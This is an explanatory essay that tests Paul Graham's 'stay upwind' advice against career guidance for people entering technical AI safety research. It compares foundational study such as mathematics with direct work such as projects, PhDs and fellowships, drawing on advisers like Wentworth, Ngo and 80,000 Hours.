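# Paul Graham's "Stay Upwind" Advice and Learning Technical AI Safety

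## What Paul Graham meant by "stay upwind"

"Stay upwind" is a rule for people who have to choose what to study or work on before they know what they eventually want to do. The programmer and essayist Paul Graham introduced it in *What You'll Wish You'd Known*, a January 2005 essay for high school students. He advised students who were unsure to choose whatever would leave them the most promising range of options afterward.

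People who want to enter technical AI safety research face a choice of this kind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) describes the field as research that makes AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful, from assessing a system's risks to controlling it after release. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* lists problems that the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wants to fund work on. They span subjects from cryptography and complexity theory to cognitive science, and no newcomer can learn all of that before starting. So newcomers must divide their time between foundations and direct work. Foundations are broadly used technical subjects such as linear algebra, probability, algorithms and programming. Direct work is AI safety research or engineering, including small supervised projects. Few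 guides for newcomers cite Graham, but many give similar advice.

### Working forward

Graham wrote the essay as a talk for a high school but never gave it, because the school authorities vetoed the plan to invite him. In it, he objected to the standard graduation speech advice not to give up on your dreams. He thought this advice binds students to a plan they made early, and he compared it to what programmers call premature optimization, which means polishing part of a program before knowing whether that part matters. Most of the work he had done in the previous ten years did not exist when he was in high school, so he could not have planned for it then.

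Graham therefore advised students to compare the steps available now and take an interesting one that opens a good set of further steps. Graduation speeches instead tell students to pick a position to hold in twenty years and ask what step today leads there. His example is a college freshman deciding between math and economics. Graham recommends math, even if the student will probably end up in economics, because a math major can get into graduate school in economics fairly easily, while an economics major will struggle to get into graduate school in math.

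The phrase comes from gliding. A glider has no engine and is always sinking through the air. It covers much less ground for each meter of height it loses when it flies against the wind than when it flies with it. A pilot who stays upwind of the good landing fields can therefore still choose among them, but one who has drifted downwind may not have enough height to get back.

Graham conceded that a high school student can't know that math is upwind of economics. He told students to look for smart people and hard problems, but warned that some academic fields write obscurely to seem deep. The best protection, he said, was to work on hard problems themselves, and a problem was too easy if they never worried that their work would turn out badly. He then shortened the rule: "In practice, 'stay upwind' reduces to 'work on hard problems.'" This is a large step, because how hard a field is differs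 from how easily people can leave it for other fields. Much of the case for the rule depends on how closely the two are correlated.

In the same essay, Graham told students to pick a project that would take less than a month, start another if it failed, and let each project suggest the next, because "it's by doing that you learn." So he didn't mean that they should spend years preparing, either.

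### "Undergraduation" and the dropout graph

Two months later Graham published *Undergraduation* (2005) in answer to computer science students who had asked him what to do in college. It does not use the word "upwind", though it is easy to confuse with the earlier essay.

Its main advice is that programmers get good by working a lot on hard problems, and that the way to make yourself do this is to find an engaging project. One of Graham's friends learned by connecting Harvard to the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, and neglected his classes so badly that Harvard threw him out for a year. Graham learned by trying to reverse-engineer SHRDLU, an early AI program. He also thought students should aim slightly higher than a job would require, as a football player bench presses more than he will ever lift in a game.

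The essay is less enthusiastic about math than its predecessor. Graham wrote that most programmers, except those in robotics, need little beyond high school math and a few ideas from the theory of computation, such as how to recognize an algorithm whose running time grows with the square of its input size. He still thought math was well worth studying for its own sake and as a source of metaphors for almost any kind of work, and he wished he had taken more of it. When he told a professor at Cornell that he was interested in AI, the professor told him to major in math. Graham never worked out whether the professor thought AI required math, or thought AI was nonsense and that studying something rigorous would cure him of his interest in it.

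The two essays are compatible, because a subject can be of little use in one job and still lead to many jobs. But since Graham denied that most programmers use much math, the case for learning it has to rest on where it leads and how it trains the mind.

"Undergraduation" also ranks subjects using a "dropout graph", which shows which subjects people leave and which they switch to. Graham knew many people who had left math for computer science because they found math too hard, and nobody who had done the opposite. He reasoned that people don't take on harder work unless the reward matches, so math was probably more worth studying. The same comparison could rank every department in a university, with those that have the least intellectual content at the bottom. This is the closest he came to a method for finding which way is upwind, though he did not present it as one.

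### The later versions

Graham returned to the phrase in *How to Do Great Work* (2023) to argue against planning too much. He wrote that a plan needs a goal one can describe in advance, so a child can decide to win a gold medal and pursue it for years, but nobody can discover natural selection that way.

In *When To Do What You Love* (2024), Graham argued that the less sure people are about what to do, the more important it is to choose options that lead to further options. People who cannot decide between kinds of work usually do not know what makes them happy, what the work is really like, or how well they could do it. His first remedy is to try the work and find out. His second is to stay upwind by making choices that will hold up whatever the answer turns out to be. He also defined the term more exactly than he had in 2005, saying that math is upwind of economics in the sense that switching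 from math to economics later will be easier than the reverse.

### The argument in four premises

Graham never set the argument out step by step. It needs four premises:

1. You do not yet know what you will want to do.
2. Transfer between fields is asymmetric: moving from field A to field B is easier than moving from B to A, and A is then upwind of B.
3. Harder subjects tend to be the upwind ones.
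4. There is time to use the options later. (Graham left this one unstated.)

Option value is the extra value of being able to choose later, beyond the value of any single path, and it comes from uncertainty. EA Forum's *Option value* explains it with an example from the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. A firm can pay $1,600 for a factory that starts at once and makes one widget a year indefinitely. A widget sells for $200 now, but next year the price will move to $300 or $100, with equal odds, and stay there. At 10% interest, $200 a year starting today is worth $2,200, so building now is worth $2,200 − $1,600 = $600 on average. If the firm waits, it builds only if the price rises. That plan is worth half of ($3,300 − $1,600) ÷ 1.1, or about $773. Being able to wait is therefore worth about $173, even though the firm gives up this year's sale.

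If the price were certain to stay at $200, waiting would be a mistake because it would reduce the project's value from $600 to about $545. A student who already knows what she wants is in that position, and the rule has little to offer her. The comparison is also imperfect because the firm learns next year's price by waiting, while a student mostly learns what a kind of work is like by trying it, as Graham himself insisted. A year of foundations that teaches her nothing about the work ahead may keep her options open without helping her choose among them. The quality of those options matters as well as their number, and *Why and how to keep your options open*, by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, considers both.

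The evidence that moving from math to economics is easier than the reverse is decent but partial. The American Economic Association's *Math Preparation for Graduate School* describes graduate economics as highly mathematical, and programs almost expect strong applicants to have taken real analysis, usually a student's first proof-based course. For *The Path to an Economics PhD*, Schlauch and Startz (2017) collected the CVs of 612 people finishing doctorates at the top 50 American economics programs. Among those who went to college in the United States, people with a major or minor in math but not economics graduated from programs ranked seven to eight places higher than people with one in economics but not math.

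That seems to support Graham, with several qualifications. Schlauch and Startz caution against treating the gap as causal, and their sample leaves out everyone who failed to get in or dropped out. When they pooled American and foreign candidates, they found no effect of undergraduate field on the chance of finishing in a top-15 program. About 87% of the American candidates had a major or minor in economics, half of them with math as well, so switching from pure math is the rarer route. Brookings' *How to expand the nation's pipeline of economics doctoral students* likewise reports that most people who earn the degree majored in economics and also took a good deal of advanced math. Finally, the study shows that mathematicians can get into economics, but it didn't examine how hard it is for economists to move into math.

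In *Nested Skills in Labor Ecosystems*, Hosseinioun, Neffke and colleagues (2023) looked for one-way dependencies between skills across the American labor market. Using survey data on what each occupation requires, they compared how often jobs that need one skill also need another, and vice versa. Jobs that need programming are more likely to need math than jobs that need math are to need programming, so they drew an arrow from math to programming. Some specialized skills, such as repairing, did not depend mainly on general ones. The results fit Graham's advice but support it less than they first appear to, because the arrow between two linked skills always points from the more common one to the rarer one. Hosseinioun and colleagues also acknowledge that they inferred what happens to individual workers from job requirements, without observing anyone learn one skill before another.

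The weakest premise is that harder subjects tend to be upwind, and Graham himself gave the best counterexample. He wrote in "Undergraduation" that medieval alchemists worked on a hard problem, but their approach was so bogus that there is little to learn from it except how people delude themselves. He said the same of the AI he had tried to learn in college, a very hard problem that people attacked with hopelessly inadequate techniques. Alchemy would easily pass the worry test, but it lacked methods that worked and could be used in another field. Graham did say that ideas from honest work on hard problems often transplant well, so the premise still holds in a narrower form, that subjects with demanding and sound methods tend to be upwind. This version is harder to use because a beginner is badly placed to judge whether a field's methods are sound.

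The dropout graph does not close that gap. Graham built it from the people he happened to know, and his other evidence is similar, including his claim that most successful people work forward from promising situations. In 2024 he noted that advice about following one's passion suffers from selection bias because it comes mostly from famously successful people. "Stay upwind" has the same problem, since we rarely hear from people who kept their options open and never did much with them.

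National figures support half of his anecdote. *Beginning College Students Who Change Their Majors Within 3 Years of Enrollment* (NCES, 2017) reports that 52% of American students who entered college in 2011–12 and first declared a math major had changed majors within three years, compared with 28% in computer science. But more students move into math than leave it. CBMS, an umbrella group of American mathematical societies, reports that 13,800 students entered college in 2011 intending to major in mathematics and that 21,800 graduated in it four years later. Computer science gained students too. These totals do not show how many people moved between the two fields, but they make it risky to rank math only by how many students leave it.

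It is also unclear what the dropouts show. Stinebrickner and Stinebrickner (2011), in *Math or Science?*, followed students' expectations through college and found that many left math and science after discovering that their ability, and so their grades, would be lower than they had expected. According to American Scientist's summary of their research, Seymour and Hewitt found no appreciable difference in performance between students who left science, math and engineering and those who stayed, and loss of interest was a common reason for leaving. The graph would measure difficulty on the first account and taste on the second, but not usefulness on either. One of the friends whose comments Graham published made a similar objection, agreeing that math is harder than computer science but doubting that it has more intellectual content or produces better thinkers.

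Keeping options open is worth less when time is short. In the widget example, if the market were to close after seven years, even the higher price would not repay a factory built in the second year, and the right to wait would be worth nothing. A glider is similarly limited by its altitude. Graham was writing for sixteen-year-olds and could assume they had decades ahead of them, but people who expect rapid AI progress may not assume the same. He did see a danger in endless preparation. "How to Do Great Work" describes people who put off an ambitious project year after year while working hard on something else, too busy to notice that they are procrastinating. His remedy was to stop occasionally and ask whether you are working on what you most want to work on. He wrote that it is fine if the answer is sometimes no when you are young, but that this gets more dangerous with age.

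## Which skills keep options open in technical AI safety

People in AI safety seldom cite Graham's rule, and then only in passing. The clearest example is a reader's comment on *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* (2022), a post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field's thinking appears. The commenter wrote that Wentworth's advice reminded them of flying upwind and quoted Graham's passages on math, economics and gliders, but added no argument.

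Saheb Gulati's *Curated AI Career Advice* includes Graham's upwind essay, "What You'll Wish You'd Known", in a long list of links about AI and careers in general. It puts Robert Miles's AI safety career advice in a separate group of wildcards and does not connect the two. Graham does have readers in the field. He wrote five of the 18 items in *A reading list for generalists*, which is aimed at people in AI safety, more than any other author. Those five cover subjects such as startup founders and how to disagree, and the upwind essay is not among them.

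### Robust bottlenecks

The post that prompted the comment is about how to plan when nobody knows how to reach the goal. A high school student who wants to be a doctor can follow known steps, but someone who wanted to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940 could not, because the existing theories didn't work and nobody knew which assumptions were wrong. Wentworth thinks someone in that position should draw up several plans, treat each one as a prediction of how things might go, and work on the subproblems that block most of them, which he calls robust bottlenecks. In 1940 these would have included building prototypes quickly, even from odd materials, and finding ways to see the electric fields inside them. Both would have been useful whichever theory turned out to be right.

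His other example is his own research. He had put most of his effort into abstraction, roughly the question of how a mind reduces a complicated world to simpler concepts. He then decided that an AI should aim for corrigibility, or readiness to accept correction, instead of human values. His research agenda hardly changed, because he thought both aims required understanding abstraction. He noted that two other alignment researchers, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, had arrived at similar problems from different directions. That is some evidence that the bottleneck is real, though people in a small field also influence one another.

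Wentworth's advice only partly resembles Graham's, because it is for researchers who have a goal but don't know how to reach it, while Graham's is for students who have no goal yet. So working on a robust bottleneck can be a poor way to keep career options open. Years of work on abstraction may help with many approaches to alignment but qualify a person for few other jobs. Another commenter restated the idea as starting with the subgoals that help on the most paths, and compared it to the writer Nassim Taleb's "seeking options". Wentworth comes closest to Graham when he says that a would-be doctor should probably major in something more widely useful than pre-med. She loses little if she does become a doctor, and benefits a good deal if she fails the entrance exam or finds she dislikes medicine.

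### What Wentworth tells students to learn

In 2021 Wentworth wrote a study guide for students who hope to work on alignment and other technical problems that nobody yet understands. The guide doesn't mention Graham. It describes training for Wentworth's own kind of research, which is theoretical and borrows mathematics from many fields. He warned that it doesn't suit people who already struggle with a normal course load. He also observed that alignment researchers give wildly different advice, which usually matches the paths they took themselves.

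His main principle is breadth over depth. A student learns a subject's questions and tools in the first exposure or two, and each further course adds less. A student who has forgotten the details still knows what to look up. Breadth matters especially for unsolved problems, he argued, because if the field's own tools were enough, somebody would already have solved the problems. The missing tool probably has to come from another field, and nobody can say in advance which one.

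Wentworth suggested choosing subjects with the aim to "be able to model anything". A student who could not describe some system mathematically, even in principle, should study a field that has good tools for describing it. For Wentworth the turning point was a course in differential equations, which took him from knowing how to model a few isolated things to being able to model all but a few.

The foundations he listed are mostly standard ones:

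- programming in several very different languages, and data structures;
- linear algebra, multivariate calculus, mechanics and differential equations;
- Bayesian probability, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief, and convex optimization, a well-behaved class of problems about finding the best value of a function;
- microeconomics and the writing of proofs.

To these he added an imaginary degree in alignment, covering machine learning, algorithms, causality, information theory and game theory. It also included biology and economics, since cells and markets are existing systems that behave somewhat like agents. He used three textbooks and took four courses for linear algebra alone, including two on linear systems. Convex optimization was one of his strongest recommendations outside the usual curriculum. He expected it to become a core subject, as linear algebra did in American colleges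 in the 1950s and 1960s.

Up to this point the guide sounds like Graham, but Wentworth did not accept that harder subjects tend to be upwind. He warned students about fields that are advertised as extremely general but are rarely useful in practice, which he said describes a lot of high-level math. To guard against this, he suggested keeping 10 to 20 hard problems in mind and trying each new tool on one of them. This gives practice in applying ideas from one field to another, and it also exposes tools that never help with anything. Graham's worry test can miss such tools, because a student of abstract algebra could pass it for years without finding a use for the subject.

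Which skills keep options open depends heavily on what a person plans to do. Real analysis, for example, is nearly required for graduate economics, but Wentworth called the first analysis course mostly useless apart from the practice in writing proofs, and told students to get that practice elsewhere.

Wentworth said in the comments that most of the program's material had taken him five or six years to learn, from high school through four years of college. He doubted that anyone could cut more than a year or two from this without better teaching materials, although he thought it plausible that some people would learn twice as fast outside college. He also stressed that nobody has to study all of it, because each subject adds something by itself.

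Other readers questioned the principle. One argued for taking a few small topics to an extreme, because some insights come only with depth. For example, the theory of formal languages helps predict which file formats attackers can exploit, though it seems purely academic at first. Another thought the list was too big to finish in a reasonable time and advised finding a mentor instead. Richard Ngo, who wrote *AGI safety career advice*, thinks people need little math to start. Wentworth's evidence is that he can trace his main ideas about alignment to many subjects. This shows that breadth worked for him, but not how he would have done with half as much study and an earlier start.

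### 80,000 Hours on degrees and career capital

The nonprofit 80,000 Hours is closer to Graham's position, because many of the people it advises have not settled on a field. Its *College advice* suggests that, all else equal, students take the most fundamental, quantitative subject they can do. It ranks mathematics first, then economics, computer science, physics and engineering, followed by political science, chemistry and biology, which are roughly tied. But it tells a student who would be mediocre at math and great at philosophy to choose philosophy.

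It gives several reasons for the ranking. People with applied math skills can move into biology, economics, computer science and many other areas. Petroleum engineers earn more than almost any other graduates, but their prospects depend on one industry. Quantitative skills are also hard to learn alone, whereas anyone can study history in their spare time. Employers also take a difficult degree as a sign of ability.

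The same guide estimates that most people never use 90% or more of what they learn in college, and that the main benefit of studying hard is the credential. If so, a math degree keeps options open partly because it impresses employers, and a person who learns the same linear algebra at home will get less of that benefit. The guide calls its advice tentative and says it is not based on in-depth research.

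An older 80,000 Hours page, *Our advice in three minutes*, said that, as a general rule, it is easier to move from a more quantitative subject to a less quantitative one. *Which jobs best advance your career?*, in the current guide, keeps a version of this claim, saying that people who have studied math can transfer into economics, physics, biology or machine learning, "but the reverse is not true." It gives no figures and says only that such subjects have historically kept more options open. Its list of graduate programs to consider starts with machine learning, followed by applied quantitative subjects such as statistics and computer science, and does not include pure math.

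80,000 Hours uses the broader term "career capital" for what a person builds up. *Career capital* divides it into skills, connections, credentials, character and runway, which is how long someone could live comfortably without an income. On this view, a year of savings or a well-connected mentor can keep options open, just as a course in probability can.

80,000 Hours has changed its advice on how to build career capital. Its older page urged readers to give more weight to flexible career capital, and reported that this led many of them to consider consulting more seriously. Its current guide says that such prestigious detours are often a wasteful form of procrastination. It recommends asking people a few steps ahead what would help most, and training on something as close as possible to the real work. It suggests that people who don't know where they want to end up ask where they would learn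 fastest, even if that is an obscure organization with an excellent mentor. Graham would have told them to ask where each choice leads. For technical AI safety, 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* says newcomers will probably need some career capital before they get an important role, but not necessarily years of it.

### Moves between five fields

The claim that some subjects are upwind of others is easier to judge by comparing particular fields, such as mathematics, software engineering, empirical machine learning, theoretical alignment and AI governance. Empirical researchers run experiments on AI models, theoretical researchers use mathematics and concepts to reason about agents and learning, and people in governance work through policy and politics. Nobody seems to have counted how many people move between these fields, so the evidence consists of individual careers and the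 judgment of advisers.

The routes out of mathematics are the best documented. 80,000 Hours profiles Bilal Chughtai, who did well in math as an undergraduate, started a doctorate in cosmology and left after a week. He took a job that would improve his programming, studied machine learning on the side and went through several fellowships. He then joined Google DeepMind to work on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside AI models. Andrew Critch, an alignment researcher at Berkeley, got so many emails from math doctoral students who wanted to switch to alignment that he published a set of steps for them. The steps were to learn the basic arguments, read three to ten technical papers, and then either publish at an AI conference or write up technical ideas of their own. He also complained that too few of the people "considering" the switch had made it.

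One person asked more than twenty AI safety researchers how to get into theoretical work, and almost all agreed that people can pick up basic machine learning theory as they go, while math usually takes more focused study. Mathematicians rarely had trouble with machine learning, but people without a mathematical background often struggled with linear algebra. The researchers also thought that alignment seldom requires the most advanced graduate math.

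Software engineers have a short route into empirical work. Daniel Ziegler left college knowing how to code and asked Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, how to enter the field. According to 80,000 Hours, he and a housemate spent six weeks studying deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn by trial and reward, reading 20 to 30 papers and programming the main algorithms themselves. Ziegler then got a job as a research engineer on OpenAI's safety team.

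It is less clear whether technical skills keep governance open as an option. *Advice for entering AI safety research* draws the field as a square with deep learning, conceptual research, governance and applications at its corners. Neighboring corners have many connections, but deep learning and governance are diagonally opposite and have few. Still, an older career review, *AI safety researcher career review*, lists AI policy among the options that a doctorate in machine learning opens. 80,000 Hours thinks that people with a graduate degree or a lot of work experience can usually get into policy after several months of reading and networking. It gives the example of Rashida Polk, who won a fellowship in technology policy after eight years as a nurse.

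The table gives the likely direction for each of the ten pairs. Several entries are inferences from what each kind of work requires.

| Pair | Easier direction | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Math and software engineering | Math to software | 80,000 Hours knew people who went from very little programming to software jobs in under six months, before AI could write much code; math takes years of cumulative study |
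| Math and empirical machine learning | Math to machine learning | Chughtai's career; advice from the twenty researchers |
| Math and theoretical alignment | Math to alignment | Critch's steps; alignment seldom needs the most advanced math |
| Math and governance | Math to governance | Policy jobs take months to enter; math is hard to learn outside a university |
| Software engineering and empirical machine learning | About even | Ziegler needed six weeks; machine learning researchers already code most days |
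| Software engineering and theoretical alignment | Alignment to software, weakly | Wentworth has theorists learn to program; many programmers lack the math |
| Software engineering and governance | Unclear | Months of preparation in either direction |
| Empirical machine learning and theoretical alignment | Alignment to machine learning, for theorists who know math | Advice from the twenty researchers |
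| Empirical machine learning and governance | Machine learning to governance | *AI safety researcher career review*, though the two fields have few connections |
| Theoretical alignment and governance | Unclear | Many connections, but no evidence about direction |

Math's wins in all four of its comparisons don't show that it is upwind of everything else, because part of its lead comes from other skills. Chughtai could not have run experiments without learning to program, and a mathematician who never learns is badly placed for both software and empirical research. Polk's career also provides little evidence for math as a way into governance, since she got there from nursing.

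A subject can be upwind of a field without being close to it. The transfer asymmetry compares how hard it is to move between two subjects in each direction, but a student who leans toward empirical safety research needs to compare how far each starting point is from that work. A good programmer may be weeks away, while a pure mathematician may be a year or more away. Graham's pilot has to be within reach of the landing fields as well as upwind of them, and no single subject in the table puts a person within easy reach of the other four. A mixture of linear algebra, probability and programming comes closer than a full degree in any one of them.

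The choice of major may matter less than all this suggests. *Advice for entering AI safety research* reports that its author majored in statistics, then earned a doctorate in computer science, and never found that the major ruled out any options. It recommends choosing the major with the fewest unwanted required courses. But both subjects are on 80,000 Hours' list of flexible quantitative subjects, so this career is weak evidence about whether a history major would have the same options.

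## The case for specialized, direct work

Many people who advise newcomers to AI safety recommend studying less and starting projects sooner. They write from their own experience and don't mention Graham, but their advice conflicts with three of his premises: that people don't yet know what they will want to do, that moving between two fields is easier in one direction, and that harder subjects tend to be upwind.

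### Planning backward from a problem

Someone who has decided to work on AI safety already has a goal, and can ask what that work requires. A research engineer in Christchurch advises newcomers to start by deciding which problems they want to solve and looking over the field's research agendas, because the skills they need depend on the problems. Someone who wants to test what AI models can do should learn Inspect, a software framework for building such tests. Interpretability calls for TransformerLens, a tool for examining the insides of language models. The engineer adds that hiring managers have little use for a good engineer who doesn't care about any of the issues.

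Planning backward leads to many of the same foundations, though. The engineer also tells everyone to learn Python, linear algebra, and some probability and calculus. After that, a student who stays upwind goes on to harder math, while one who plans backward learns the tools of a particular kind of research.

Choosing AI safety also leaves open which methods to learn. When Dan Hendrycks began his doctorate at Berkeley, most of the safety community focused on reinforcement learning, but he chose to work on deep learning. Much of the field now studies language models. A student who had planned backward from the field's interests at that time would have learned some methods that later mattered less, though the programming and linear algebra would have stayed useful. The student might not have lost much time, since Daniel Ziegler spent only six weeks on deep reinforcement learning before OpenAI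 hired him. Keeping options open matters less when a specialty takes weeks rather than years to learn.

Ngo warns in *AGI safety career advice* that most research projects fail, and so do most research directions. He thinks newcomers overrate several directions, including Wentworth's work on abstraction. In *So you want to work on technical AI safety*, gw (2024) observes that sensible people argue both for and against most research areas. gw recommends that beginners choose something reasonable that suits them, and move on if their original reasons don't hold up.

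So the first premise still applies to many people who are certain they want to work on AI safety, because they don't know which part of it they will end up in. But they need a narrower kind of flexibility than Graham's college freshman does. Whether a skill transfers between research directions matters more than whether it would get them into graduate school in economics.

### How 80,000 Hours changed its emphasis

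80,000 Hours has been through a similar argument. Its career guide had favored flexible career capital because the most important opportunities would probably change unpredictably. 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017) lists among the year's challenges that people misunderstood its views on career capital and were choosing options it didn't always agree with. A reader later complained that the review favored narrow career capital while the guide still recommended the opposite. 80,000 Hours apologized and added a note to the guide.

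Ngo summarized 80,000 Hours' reasons for the change in a debate with a member of its staff. First, narrow career capital is usually more useful to people who focus on the organization's top problem areas. Second, people can also build good career capital in jobs that do a lot of good immediately. Third, some of the top problem areas need committed people soon, which makes spending years on preparation a bigger drawback.

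Ngo was not convinced. In *The career and the community* (2019) he had argued that most people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, should spend at least their first few years building career capital, though he admitted that many of his claims were unsubstantiated. In the debate he argued that the movement had fitted its advice too closely to the jobs it considered important at the time. He thought that if it had been more modest five years earlier, more members would have had general skills, or experience in areas such as politics that had since become priorities. Another reader pointed out that 80,000 Hours had changed its views so often that it was hard to be optimistic about targeting the skill shortages of five or ten years ahead. The reply was that its priority careers were unlikely to stop being useful in that time.

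This is Graham's argument from uncertainty, applied to a movement instead of a student. Ngo's earlier post was for people who might work on any of several causes. By May 2023 he was telling people that they could get started in alignment research quickly, but he was then addressing readers who already agreed with him that AI safety was the most important cause.

The 2017 review also contains some evidence for staying upwind. More than half of the people who moved toward technical AI safety because of 80,000 Hours were in their early or middle twenties and had studied a quantitative subject at university before becoming interested in the field. Their degrees had made the field accessible to them before they chose it. However, 80,000 Hours had chosen the strongest applicants to coach, and the review doesn't compare them with people who had other degrees.

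### How much math the work needs

Ngo thinks people from physics and mathematics often overestimate how much theory they need before they start, because they don't realize how much shallower deep learning is than their own fields. He thinks first-year undergraduate math is enough to begin, and people can learn the rest as they go. He considers coding a much more important prerequisite, although he wrote this before AI systems could do as much of the coding as they do now.

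In *ML Safety Research Advice*, Gabe M (2024) similarly says that empirical work requires only basic probability, partial derivatives and the chain rule, and a few matrix operations. The post includes a 12-hour crash course, with five hours on the general ideas of machine learning, three on how neural networks learn from their errors, and four on language models. It also warns of "mathification", in which researchers add unnecessary math to a paper to please conference reviewers, or sometimes to confuse them. If Gabe M is right, the obscure writing Graham warned about also appears in papers full of equations, where a student looking for hard problems might not suspect it.

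None of this refutes the transfer asymmetry, but if deep learning is shallow, a mathematician's extra years of study gain little for this purpose.

Ngo's advice for empirical researchers would leave an aspiring theorist badly underprepared. He says that alignment theory seems to require exceptional mathematical skill, a deep understanding of machine learning theory and good philosophical intuitions. Ramana Kumar, an AI safety researcher, recommends that people who don't specialize in machine learning get a strong background in math and computer science and then learn about many other subjects, possibly including economics, parts of psychology and the philosophy of science. Wentworth's study guide is similarly broad.

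In the summer of 2023, a student took an online University of Illinois class in the mathematics of machine learning, with about 40 recorded lectures, homework, exams, and two programming projects that took an hour or two each. The student reported that the course helped with reading research. Afterward, the student skimmed a reinforcement learning paper for 40 minutes and recognized ideas such as PAC learning, a mathematical account of when a program can learn reliably from examples.

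Even so, the student hesitated to recommend the course to people new to alignment, and thought they might do better to start with programming, basic probability and linear algebra, and deep learning. A classmate with a linguistics degree, who had developed language software for a government agency, found the material too difficult and dropped out. The student worried that people who had this experience would conclude they were unsuited to AI safety as a whole, rather than to one part of it. The student got an A but found the course hard, decided theory was probably a bad fit, and later began a practical machine learning curriculum.

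The account also includes a point against Graham's third premise, though it is only one student's guess. The student suspected that theorists have more trouble than empirical researchers finding work outside alignment, because many more companies want machine learning engineers. If so, theory, the harder specialty, leaves a person with fewer jobs to choose from.

### Projects and courses

The doctoral student who majored in statistics thinks classes are essential for learning basic ideas and how to think, but easy to overrate. Projects develop research skills better, and papers matter more than grades in research careers. The student once tried, without success, to take hard classes, get excellent grades and do great research all at once. But the projects don't have to be about AI safety, and the student recommends learning the standard prerequisites online to save time for classes that are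 harder to replace.

Reading can also be a project. *Vael Gates's Shortform* reports advice from Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, to read 40 to 50 papers in one area, take notes on each, and then write something that brings them together. Casper said he would trade any class he had taken for one of these "deep dives", even if it took about four months. This kind of study is specialized and produces work that other people can judge.

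Gabe M warns, "Beware of studying too much," and recommends one or two machine learning classes followed by many manageable projects with good collaborators or a mentor. According to gw, who has a doctorate in combinatorics, spending three to six months only on upskilling is usually inefficient. Someone who starts a project will soon find out what they don't know and will have something to show an employer. People who can't program at all are an exception and should spend some time learning. *Next steps after AGISF at UMich*, written for students who had finished an introductory AI safety course, describes two extreme plans, learning everything before doing anything and doing something before learning anything.

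Graham would agree with most of this, since he also wanted students to learn from projects. These writers mostly argue against studying first and working later, which he never recommended. They differ from him on which projects to choose. Graham wanted students to follow their interest, while Ngo tells people to replicate published machine learning papers and then try to extend the results.

Small projects also let people find out cheaply what a kind of work is like. The student in the mathematics course learned this only by completing a class that cost undergraduates $1,272. The student now suggests that people first spend 30 minutes on an introduction to writing proofs to see whether they enjoy it.

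### The case for a doctorate

Adam Gleave defends a longer route into the field in a post, written with Ortega and McGowan, that mainly presents his own opinions. He thinks AI safety is short of research leads, meaning people who can come up with new research ideas, judge which are worth pursuing, and decide what to do with the results. He recommends a PhD as the default training for research leads, but not for most other roles. He says people who want to get good at running experiments should join a good team as research engineers, because they will learn that skill faster there.

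His main reason is feedback. A student may need six months to test an idea, but an experienced mentor can often say immediately whether it looks promising. A student who proposes an idea every week therefore learns much more quickly than one who has to finish each project to find out. Independent researchers usually lack this help, and engineers mostly carry out other people's ideas. *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, by the AI safety course provider BlueDot, describes a research lead as a recognized expert with publications and collaborations to prove it, which is the kind of record a PhD should produce.

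A reader objected that many PhD programs teach bad methods, sometimes encourage fraud, and reward writing that obscures more than it explains. Gleave agreed that some research groups are like this and that students should avoid them. But he said that even a PhD without an outstanding advisor teaches habits such as comparing a new method with a baseline, repeating an experiment with different random starting points, and reporting how uncertain the results are. He often finds these habits missing from AI safety research by people who have had neither a PhD nor close supervision. This is a reason for beginners to learn some statistics before relying on their own experiments.

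Gleave acknowledged that he couldn't tell how much the training itself helps, because PhD programs may admit people who would have become good researchers anyway. He also warned that a PhD does little to teach students whether their results matter for safety.

His argument gives only limited support to studying foundations first. A PhD is mostly research, so a student who chooses AI safety as the subject is doing supervised direct work in it. The statistics major notes that a student can leave after a year or two, sometimes with a master's degree, and that people who put off applying can usually apply later. This leaves more options open than the roughly five years it takes to become a research lead might suggest.

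Interviews with eleven AI safety researchers show how common this path has been in the field. All had studied STEM subjects in college, most often computer science or math. Three had dropped out of PhD programs, and almost all the others had finished one or were still in one. Most had also done research as undergraduates, often on subjects other than AI safety. They thought researchers should be very comfortable with at least linear algebra, probability and calculus, which is somewhat more than Gabe M asks for.

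Both sides can use these interviews, since the quantitative degrees fit Graham's advice and the early research fits his critics' view. But the eleven interviewees were not a random sample, and the interviewer acknowledged survivorship bias. Because nobody who tried to enter the field and failed was interviewed, we can't tell which part of the interviewees' training made the difference.

### What fellowships and employers select for

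More recent evidence comes from 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), in which 38 leaders of organizations working on AI safety described what they wanted in applicants. They strongly emphasized public work, such as projects, blog posts and useful tools, because it shows that a person can do the job. Several said that talented people, or people with one to three years of relevant experience, could learn enough about AI safety from a short course or fellowship to get hired. But they made an exception for technical research, so this quick route is not the one most readers of technical guides are looking for.

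MATS Research, which runs a fellowship that pairs new researchers with mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Organizations had too few senior researchers to supervise beginners, so they looked for people who could work independently. They gave the most weight to whether someone they trusted had already worked with the candidate, ahead of credentials, interviews and publications. The scarcest skill was "research taste", the ability to choose promising questions and plan projects of the right size. People usually develop it by doing research with someone who already has it, so these findings favor direct work over more courses. MATS Research calls its report a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. It also has an interest in the conclusion, because its fellowship provides much the same experience that employers said they wanted.

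*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, although it projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete one in 2026. MATS reports that 80% of its participants from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, but other programs may do worse. Even the best assessments predict candidates' performance only moderately well, so programs also reject good applicants. Someone who prepares for a single fellowship therefore needs a second plan, and general programming or machine learning skills make one easier to find.

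Beginners may need foundations to get into a fellowship or job even when the work makes little use of them. The engineer in Christchurch says that technical fellowships often require coding interviews, and recommends practicing on LeetCode, a website of short programming problems. gw gives job seekers the same advice and says they need to know the basic data structures and algorithms and should be able to solve a medium-difficulty problem in under half an hour. Both doubt that these tests measure what researchers do every day. But a beginner who skips algorithms because empirical research rarely needs them could fail the coding interview.

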